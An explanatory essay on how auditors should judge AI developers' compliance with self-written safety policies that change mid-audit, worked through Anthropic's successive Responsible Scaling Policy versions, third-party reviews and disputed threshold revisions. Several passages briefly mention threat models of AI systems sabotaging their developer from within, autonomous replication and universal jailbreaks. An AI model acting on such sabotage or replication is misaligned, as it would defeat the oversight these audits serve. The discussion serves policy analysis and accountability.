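# Auditing AI developers when their safety commitments change during the audit period

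## What an audit of an AI safety policy tests, and how often the policy changes

An audit compares what an organisation did with a set of rules that apply to it, called the audit criteria. The auditor gathers evidence from records, interviews, logs and tests, and reports each mismatch with the criteria as a finding. Tax and food inspectors work this way, using rules that the taxpayer or restaurant did not write. Companies that build the most capable AI models, however, wrote most of the rules for managing severe risks from their models themselves, and they often change them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had six successive versions of its main safety policy in force during 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept to its policy that year must first establish which version applied at the time.

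An audit can cover a single day or a stretch of time, called the audit period. Company accounts include both kinds of statement. The balance sheet shows what the firm owned and owed on a particular day, such as 31 December, while the profit-and-loss account covers the whole year. Auditing a period is harder when the rules change during it, because a year may fall under several versions of a rule, while a single day normally falls under one.

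A safety policy, which some companies call a scaling policy or a frontier safety framework, sets out how a developer will manage the most severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses one of these thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to maintain or improve specific protections for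 models past that threshold, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

A model specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, ranks the sources of instructions, so the model should normally follow a business that has built a product on it over a user of that product when their instructions conflict. An auditor checking a specification therefore has to examine what the model did, whereas checking a safety policy mainly involves examining what the company did.

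Some commitments in a safety policy are easy to test. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, and will share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. A reviewer can check both commitments with little more than publication dates and a distribution list. Other parts of the policy are harder to test. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, and competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which tests whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which tests whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is enough to control the risk. A company could pass either one and fail the other. They also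 prefer "review" to "audit" for checks against rules that a company has imposed on itself, since audits tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance. This difference affects how much a reader should trust the result, but both reviews and audits need a fixed text to compare conduct with, so a policy that changes during the period under review is a problem for either.

### Who checks at present

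Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had both promised third-party compliance reviews by the time Homewood and colleagues wrote. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to commissioning one "on approximately an annual basis". The reviewer is to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments, not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review, and the policy does not require it to. For outside reviews of its Risk Reports, however, Anthropic will ask the reviewer to publish the findings.

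The nearest thing to a public compliance result is a self-review. When it replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old text:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation, which on one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment to the policy.
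- Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Its list is candid and fairly specific, but the company chose the evidence and assessed its own lapses in the same announcement that introduced the replacement rules.

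Most public outside scrutiny comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and METR has mainly reviewed arguments. In March 2026 METR (2026) assessed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May it published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. It was a lighter review of a section from the August report, based only on the text of Anthropic's internal report.

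None of these is a compliance review in Homewood's sense. METR asks whether the case for low risk is sound, which is arguably the more important question, but a company could make a sound case while ignoring many of its own procedures. The two kinds of review overlap when they assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a judgement depends on how the threshold is worded, and Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July, one week before the 15 July date.

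In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) introduced evaluators who will work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could, among other things, verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators will see far more than evaluators who only receive documents, but both need to know which version of the commitments to verify.

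Proposals for how to run compliance reviews contain little about policy changes during the audit period. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for these reviews. In the least ambitious, a big accounting firm occasionally reviews compliance with the framework as the company wrote it. In the most ambitious, the review takes place every 12 months, uses domain experts and technical evidence, and starts by translating the framework into a list of specific controls that the company either has or has not put in place. This translation makes the review more rigorous, but it is also the step that policy revisions affect most. A reviewer who drew up a list of controls from Anthropic's policy in January 2026 would have had to rebuild it after a complete rewrite in February, then check it against four further versions by mid-July.

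In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues go further and propose four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Continuous verification would at least catch each policy revision as it happened, but the auditor would have to review every one.

### Nine versions in under three years

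The table lists the date each version of Anthropic's policy took effect and the number of days until the next version replaced it. The dates come from Anthropic's own change log in version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Days in force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | New system of thresholds and required safeguards; longer interval between evaluations |
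| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | Additional and subdivided thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Complete rewrite; first provision for Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | New wording of the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power over external review for the trust that helps govern Anthropic |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | New wording of a chemical and biological weapons threshold |
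| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 150 by 5 December | Further change to the automated research threshold; coverage dates for Risk Reports |

Version 1.0 lasted more than a year. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 lasted a total of 134 days. Version 3.4 appears to be still in force in early December 2026. If it stays in force through the end of the year, an audit of calendar 2026 will have to cover 54 days under version 2.2, then those four short-lived versions, then 177 days under 3.4.

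A shorter audit period makes a policy change during the audit less likely, but one can still happen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside four developers, covered just one month, from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on the ninth day. This wasn't a problem for METR, because it was assessing risk and didn't need a policy to assess against. A compliance review of the same period would have had to deal with two policies that differ in structure as well as wording.

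Assessments tied to a single day are less exposed to policy changes, but the policy can still change before they are published. Since July, each Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the policy each lasted 27 days. Had the coverage-date rule existed in the spring, either version could have been adopted and replaced between a report's coverage date and its publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August partly addresses this problem with a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which has separate entries for thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance.

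Version numbers are a crude measure of how much a policy has changed. Version 3.0 replaced the whole document, whereas version 2.2 amended a footnote, though that amendment took all sophisticated insiders out of the scope of a security standard that had previously excluded only some of them. Version numbers also miss changes to related documents. Anthropic keeps its goals for improving safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can alter without changing the policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, after declaring it complete. The rules for staff who want to report a breach of the policy are in another document. Anthropic released a new edition of those rules internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, so for some weeks outsiders could not have known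 the current text.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had revised its safety policy only somewhat more often than its main competitors. It had issued four versions, while Google DeepMind had issued three of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025) and OpenAI two of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023 and April 2025). All three companies replaced their policy at least once during 2025, so an annual review of any of them for that year would have had to deal with a policy change during the review period. Anthropic's pace of revision clearly differed from the others' only in the spring of 2026.

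Developers have decent reasons to revise their policies often. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and it made the changes in version 3.1 after readers pointed out that a passage about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. It would be unreasonable to keep a known ambiguity just to make a future audit easier. But a developer that can clarify a rule can also weaken it just before it would have broken it, and the two kinds of revision can look much alike from the outside.

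### What a change leaves the auditor to decide

In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in version 1.0 of its safety policy. Version 2.0, adopted that October, allows six months, so the same timing would have complied with it. Version 1.0 seems the right one for a reviewer to apply, since it was in force at the time, but a reviewer who began in November 2024 from the policy on Anthropic's website would have found no breach. The choice is less clear for work that starts under one version and finishes under the next.

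Anthropic said it amended the policy because testing every three months had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be right, but the company also missed the three-month limit before doubling it. A reviewer has to decide whether to report the doubling as a finding or treat it as background because the company was free to amend its policy.

Audit results are hard to compare across years when the policy's limits change. Suppose a reviewer finds one late evaluation in the first year and none in the second, but the time limit doubled in between. The company may still have been slower in the second year. To find out, the reviewer has to measure both years against the same limit.

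## Which version applies to which action

Anyone auditing Anthropic's conduct in 2026 has six versions of the policy to choose from and needs a rule for choosing. There are at least five possible rules. The auditor could judge each act by the version in force on the day it took place, or apply a single version to the whole audit period: the one in force at the start, the one in force at the end, the strictest one in force during the period, or the one specified in the engagement terms (the contract between the auditor and the company). All five rules lead to the same findings when a revision only corrects typing errors, but they can lead to very different findings when a revision changes what the company has committed to do.

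### Five candidate rules

The natural starting point is the version in force on the day of the action. The people who made the decision could consult that version but not a later one, so it seems unfair to judge them by any other. Under this rule, later revisions also can't create or erase a breach. Outsiders can usually tell which version applied, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version no later than its effective date. But the company decides when to change the text, so if it expects to miss a deadline on Friday, it can repeal the deadline on Thursday. An auditor who checks only Friday's version would then find no breach.

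The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Mowshowitz would rather see developers honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, and wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while an event is pending. But Mowshowitz concedes that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones.

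Fixing the text at the start of the period would prevent a company from rewriting its obligations halfway through and protect people who had planned around the earlier text. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0, thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, legislators have also used developers' safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

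However, the version in force at the start of the audit period can become irrelevant. On 1 January 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force, and it did not require the company to publish Risk Reports. An auditor who applied it all year would look for the older Capability Reports, which Anthropic stopped being required to produce in February, and would overlook the Risk Reports that replaced them. The auditor would also miss commitments that were strengthened mid-year. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required the company only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, when choosing external reviewers. Since 29 April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice. If Anthropic had appointed a reviewer in June without that approval, an auditor using the January or February text would have missed the breach.

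Auditors could instead apply the version in force at the end of the period. A reader deciding whether to trust Anthropic now probably cares most about its present rules, and the company has had the most time to fix drafting mistakes in the latest text. But the auditor would be judging earlier actions by rules that nobody could have read at the time. Since 8 July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. The company says its February report already met this standard. If it hadn't, an auditor using the July text would have reported a breach of a rule that didn't exist until four months later. Relaxations cause a worse problem, since one adopted on 30 December would excuse breaches of the stricter rule from the whole year.

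Judging by the strictest version removes the reward for loosening a rule mid-period, and an action that passes under the strictest wording passes under all of them. But this standard is hard to apply because one version can be stricter on some points and looser on others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, is stricter than earlier versions about disclosing redactions and less strict about which employees see the unredacted text. The auditor would have to take the most demanding wording of each clause and enforce a composite policy that no board ever approved. Sometimes it isn't clear which wording of a clause is the most demanding. Anthropic narrowed access to unredacted reports because some of the information was sensitive enough to call for tighter compartmentalisation, so the old clause is stricter as a transparency rule and the new one as a security rule. Using the strictest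 version also discourages developers from trying out demanding rules, because they would have to answer for a rule they tried for a month over the whole period.

If the engagement terms specify a version, everyone knows the criteria before work begins and the auditor has to build the list of controls only once. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this, perhaps by accident. Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 commit the company to commissioning a review of whether it adhered to "this policy's main procedural commitments", which could mean the commitments in that version alone or those in the Responsible Scaling Policy through all its revisions. Under the first reading, a review commissioned in the autumn of 2026 would leave everything before 8 July unexamined. The contract is an obvious place to settle the point, but the company under review is a party to it and may prefer a version that it knows it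 has met. The specified version may also be replaced soon after the contract is signed. A contract signed in March 2026 that specified version 3.0 would have been out of date on 2 April. The parties also still need a reason to choose one version over another, and for that they have to turn to the other four rules.

### Who must see the unredacted Risk Report

Anthropic's rule on sharing Risk Reports with its staff shows how much the verdicts can differ. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, apparently meaning employees with ordinary internal access. That duty lasted until 8 July 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with all regular-clearance staff. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the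 change.

Anthropic issued two reports, one before that date and one after. It issued the first in late February, under version 3.0. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) records that Anthropic published the second on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. Version 3.4 was in force on both of those dates.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many employees received the unredacted text of either report, so this example uses hypothetical conduct. Suppose the company gave each unredacted report to 250 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the rest of its regular-clearance staff. Suppose also that the audit covers calendar 2026, version 3.4 stays in force until 31 December, and a contract signed in June specifies version 3.3, which still had the old sharing rule.

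| Rule for choosing the version | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| In force on the day | Breach (3.0) | Compliant (3.4) |
| In force at the start of 2026 | No such duty (2.2) | No such duty (2.2) |
| In force at the end of 2026 | Compliant (3.4) | Compliant (3.4) |
| Strictest on staff access | Breach (3.0) | Breach (3.0) |
| Specified in the contract | Breach (3.3) | Breach (3.3) |

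Only the version in force on the day gives different verdicts for the two reports. Anthropic did the same thing both times, but it owed its staff more in February than in August. The strictest version and the June contract both produce a breach in August for conduct that the published policy allowed. The closing version clears the February report because of a permission that Anthropic gave itself more than four months later.

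The opening version is the worst choice because it makes findings depend on when the audit year begins. An auditor using it would reach no verdict for calendar 2026, because Anthropic had not yet created Risk Reports on 1 January. If the audit year began on 24 February instead, the auditor would find two breaches.

If Anthropic sent both unredacted reports to all its regular-clearance staff, and there are at least 200 of them, the choice of version doesn't matter, because the company complied with every version that required it to share them internally. An auditor can therefore test the conduct against the most demanding wording first and stop if the company passes. The auditor needs to justify the choice of version only when the company has relied on looser wording in a newer or older one.

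For actual findings, the version in force on the day of the action seems the best default. It doesn't depend on the dates of the audit period or on contract negotiations, and the company can't change it after acting. Its weakness is that a company can repeal a commitment just before doing something the commitment prohibited. An auditor can largely make up for this by reporting, next to the finding, any policy change during the period that changed the result. Here the auditor would report that the August distribution complied with the policy but would have breached the version in force before 8 July.

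### Training under one version, release under the next

Developers take months to train and test a model, so a policy can easily change before the model is released. The auditor can avoid much of the difficulty by treating training and release as separate actions, each with its own date. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy makes this fairly easy because it attaches different duties to each.

That version relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. Each level had a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a deployment standard, which governs its use. ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. ASL-4 was to come later, for more capable models, and its security standard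 would have to protect against theft by states. If a model in training became as capable as one that already needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to pause training until that security was in place. Anthropic could train the model without meeting the ASL-3 deployment standard, but had to meet it, or have interim measures giving the same assurance, before releasing the model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about a week after version 2.2 took effect, so it must have done most of the training under earlier versions. Version 2.2 removed more insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. An auditor who applied the version in force on each day would use the narrower standard from 14 May and the broader one for any earlier day on which ASL-3 security was required. An auditor who used the version in force at the end of 2025 would apply the narrower standard to the training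 as well, while one who used the version from the start of that year would judge the release by wording that Anthropic had already replaced.

Testing is harder to assign to a version, because the company does it before release but needs it for release. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish a full capability assessment within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Version 2.1 lasted only 44 days, so a month-long assessment that began on 20 April 2025 would have started under one version and ended under the other. If the new version had required a test that the old one did not, the old tests should not have been enough to release the model, because a release must meet the conditions in force on the day it happens. That seems harsh on a team that finished testing a week before the change, but the company wrote the new conditions and chose their effective date, so it could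 have added a transition clause for work in progress. Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 contain no such clause, and an auditor should not add one afterwards.

Some lapses begin under one version and continue under the next. The Next Web describes one from the August report that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The gap began under version 2.2 and outlasted version 3.0.

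An auditor can split such a lapse at the date of the change. Up to 23 February 2026, version 2.2 allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users only if Anthropic could demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. From 24 February, Anthropic was committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers and the access controls for people exempt from them. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors lacked adequate screening, and the software flag that disabled blocking also disabled logging. This seems hard to reconcile with either commitment, but the auditor would still need to write two findings because the criteria differ. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, which is relevant to how serious the findings are but not to whether there was a breach.

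### Deadlines that recur

A recurring duty can't be divided neatly between the old and new versions of a commitment, because the company either meets the deadline or misses it. For example, when Anthropic's evaluations were three days late in 2024, it judged itself by the version in force when the deadline passed. In its self-review, it counted the delay as a failure to meet the old limit, even though it was doubling that limit at the same time.

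This was the right choice because the breach was complete before the rule changed. An auditor covering calendar year 2024 would reach the same result by applying the version in force at the start of the year or the strictest version, but not by applying the version in force at the end of the year.

Anthropic explained that the delay had improved the evaluations by giving its teams time to draw out the model's abilities more fully. An auditor could accept this as mitigation and still report the lateness. The company also described the old definition of the interval as ambiguous, which is more troublesome because, on another reading, the three-day delay could cease to count as one. The policy lets the company settle such questions itself. Under version 2.2, unintentional ambiguities were left to the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge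 of carrying out the policy. In the 2026 versions, that officer still makes the judgement calls on interpretation. An auditor should therefore ask which reading the company adopted and when. A reading written down before the deadline deserves more weight than one reached after the company missed it.

If the rule changes before a deadline arrives, the new version sets the deadline. Suppose a company last evaluated its models on 1 August 2024 under a three-month rule, making the next round due on 1 November. On 15 October it adopts a six-month interval, which moves the deadline to 1 February 2025. The company can then evaluate in December without breaching its commitment. An outsider who expected results in November could still reasonably complain, and the auditor should record that the company extended the deadline about two weeks before it fell due.

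Shortening an interval creates the opposite problem, because the new deadline may already have passed. Suppose a company last ran an evaluation on 1 January under a six-month rule, then cuts the interval to three months on 1 May. Counting three months from January gives a deadline of 1 April, a month before the change, so the company would be in breach from the first day of its stricter policy. A fairer method is to use the earlier of the old deadline (1 July) and one full new interval after the change (1 August), which makes the evaluation due on 1 July. This method never gives the company more time than it had before or sets a deadline that has already passed.

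Many recurring duties stay the same from one version to the next. Anthropic's August Risk Report came out less than six months after the February one, and four new versions took effect in between. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both set the interval for Risk Reports at three to six months, so the choice of version makes no difference here.

### Revising a report after the policy has changed

The February Risk Report has more than one version. METR reviewed its section on automated research and, by the time it finished, expected Anthropic to change the text. METR (2026) therefore published two reviews in May, one of the report it originally received and one of the revision it expected. It recommended that readers refer to the original review, and said it would publish a further update if the final text contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

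Anthropic updated the report on 26 May 2026, the day version 3.3 took effect. Publishing the original in February and publishing the revision were separate acts, so an auditor who judges by the version in force would apply 3.0 to the original and 3.3 to the revision. Neither version gives the time of day it takes effect. The simplest convention is to treat a version as in force for the whole of its effective date, which puts the revision under 3.3 even if Anthropic posted it before the policy that day.

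Not everything in the revised report is a new act, though. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which the February report had assessed under the old wording. If Anthropic left those pages unchanged in May, it did not reassess the threshold, and it would be odd to fault the company for not applying a definition that came three months after it wrote them. An auditor might reasonably apply the new version only to the passages that changed, unless the company presents the whole report as a current assessment.

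By contrast, the staff-sharing rule entitled regular-clearance staff to the "final" unredacted report under both versions. After 26 May the final report was presumably the revised one, so sending them only the February text would not have been enough. Anthropic's policy has no separate procedure for revising a published Risk Report, so it is unclear whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a revision as they approve a new report. They probably should if the revision affects a risk rating.

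Anthropic has since also corrected the February report, whose writers had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, The Next Web reports, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The evidence had changed, and the auditor should keep this separate from changes to the policy. The auditor can fairly use facts that emerged in April to judge whether the February rating was correct. Whether Anthropic broke its policy in giving that rating depends instead on what version 3.0 required of the people who wrote the report. That version required Anthropic to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and an honest team could have done so and still missed this source of risk.

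### Repealing a promise before its trigger arrives

Many commitments in a safety policy require the company to do a certain thing if a model reaches a certain level. If each action is judged by the text in force on the day, a company that repeals such a commitment before a model reaches that level never breaks it. This is the most serious problem with that rule, and it has arisen in practice.

In version 1.0, Anthropic used ASL labels for both models and safeguards. GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the commitment in the 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". That commitment was meant to prevent the company from reaching a dangerous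 level of ability with no agreed plan for the next one.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The policy in force at the time did not fully define ASL-4. Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics of AI, argued that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises without clearly saying so.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose each change and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds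 for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations" (tests that would show a model approaching the threshold) and that these were still missing.

Both sides have a point about the definition. Version 2.2 describes two capabilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards: a large boost to state weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. But Anthropic wrote little about the safeguards themselves, mainly that it planned to add more information in a future update. That update never came. In the next version, the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels because it considered such lists too rigid.

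The spokesperson's answer about the date of the change was incomplete. The October 2024 revision limited the ASL labels to safeguards, but Anthropic's change log lists the decision to drop the promise under version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, less than two months before Claude Opus 4 was released. Anthropic's stated reason was that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so planning level by level would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic mentioned the new promise on its public updates page, but readers could learn that the old one had been dropped only from the change log or a marked-up copy of the policy.

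The replacement is weaker in one important respect, because it moved the final deadline for working out ASL-4 back by one level. The 2023 promise required Anthropic to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2 instead required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for a threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

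Anthropic committed no breach under the version in force when it released the model, or under the version in force at the end of 2025. The version at the start of 2025 apparently still contained the promise, so an auditor who used it would probably report a breach, as would one who applied the strictest version of the year. These last two rules are less practical, but in this case they reveal something that readers of an audit would want to know. Mowshowitz's complaint about pending events also applies fully, since a promise about what to do at ASL-3 is worth little if it can lapse just before ASL-3 arrives.

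The auditor need not report a breach of a promise that no longer existed. But the repeal was itself an act, taken on a known date under version 2.0, so the auditor can check whether the company followed that version's procedure for changes. The auditor can also report that the company dropped the promise within two months of the event it was meant to govern, and let readers draw their own conclusions about the timing.

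This might still be an ordinary breach, depending on when training began. According to Obsolete, the 2023 policy required the ASL-4 thresholds and warning signs before Anthropic trained ASL-3 models, not just before it released them. If that wording was still in force in early 2025, and if Claude Opus 4 counts as an ASL-3 model even though Anthropic applied the safeguards only provisionally, then the requirement applied from the start of training. Claude Opus 4 came out in late May, so it may well have been in training before 31 March, while the commitment was still in force. To settle this, an auditor would need the training dates and the exact text of version 2.0.

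## When a new definition weakens a threshold

An auditor who judges each act by the policy version in force at the time should also report any policy change that altered a result. Developers' own labels are a poor guide to which changes did. In the change log for version 2.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic listed one item as a clarification of its security threat models, but the same item dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks. In these attacks, someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

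A new definition can be a clarification, a relaxation, a tightening or a correction. A clarification doesn't change which cases the threshold covers. A relaxation exempts at least one case that the old text covered, and a tightening covers at least one that the old text exempted. A correction also changes which cases are covered, but only where the old text didn't serve its purpose. One change can be both a correction and a relaxation, because correction describes the reason for a change, while relaxation and tightening describe its direction.

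Anthropic has made each kind of change. In version 3.1 of its policy, it added that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. This was a clarification, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented such a pause. Requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve external reviewers tightened the policy. In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a prompt for further testing. The company had concluded that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3. This change relaxed the policy, and it was also a correction if that conclusion was right.

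Sometimes a developer announces a clarification and a relaxation together. In one sentence of its 2024 self-review, Anthropic reported clarifying the interval between evaluations and doubling it, which allowed more time to pass between evaluations.

### A test that uses cases

An auditor can sort most changes in three steps:

1. List the cases that the old text caught, along with a few that it narrowly missed. The policy's own examples, the developer's threat models and its past test results are good places to look.
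2. Run each case through the new text and note whether the answer changes, and in which direction.
3. Find out what the developer knew about its next model when it made the change, including test results, the planned release date and the state of its safeguards.

The first two steps show whether the new definition weakens the threshold, and anyone with both texts can do them. The third usually needs internal records. It helps auditors judge how far to believe the stated reason for the change, but a loosened rule is looser whatever the developer knew at the time. A developer has little to gain from narrowing a rule when no model is near the threshold, but may have a lot to gain from doing so a week before a release.

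The test is harder to apply when the old text was ambiguous. A "clarification" may then adopt the looser of two readings, so the auditor should compare it with the reading the developer had been using. If the developer says the change corrects a rule that missed its purpose, that purpose has to appear in something written before the change. Otherwise, a developer could describe any relaxation as a correction.

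### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard covered theft by Anthropic's own employees as well as by outsiders. Before version 2.2, it explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote in the new version excluded two wider groups, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

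| Person trying to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to those systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who can request temporary access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee with persistent access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| Unsophisticated employee working for a foreign state | Apparently in scope | Out of scope |
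| Highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Everyone whose status changed had been covered by the old definition and was not covered by the new one. The revision therefore relaxed the threshold, though Anthropic's updates page called it a "minor revision".

Whether the change was minor depends on how many people the footnote covers. Soon after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covers all work with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the technical staff. Greenblatt also noted that criminal hackers, who stayed in scope, typically break in by taking over an employee's account. It is unclear whether the footnote excuses Anthropic from defending against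 such attacks. Outsiders can't determine how many people the footnote covers, but an auditor could do so in an afternoon from access records.

Anthropic argued, in effect, that the new definition corrected the old one. ASL-3 security applied at two capability thresholds. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The second covered automating the work of a junior researcher, where the danger came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

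The argument about weapons is plausible, but it doesn't match Anthropic's stated purpose. Version 2.2 describes the ASL-3 standards as protection against misuse and theft "by non-state adversaries", and an engineer who steals the weights to sell them is a non-state adversary. If theft hardly matters at that threshold, as the argument about research suggests, Anthropic seems to have had little reason to keep requiring ASL-3 security there at all.

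Greenblatt disputed both arguments on their merits. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. In addition, ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, not just the first model that required it.

The third step of the test is less favourable to Anthropic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had begun to put ASL-3 measures in place because it expected upcoming models to need them. It therefore changed the standard while preparing to meet it. Greenblatt suspected that the measures Anthropic had ready satisfied the new wording but not the old, in which case it might have been in breach before 14 May. Greenblatt also allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have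 met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or might have decided only after 14 May that the model needed ASL-3.

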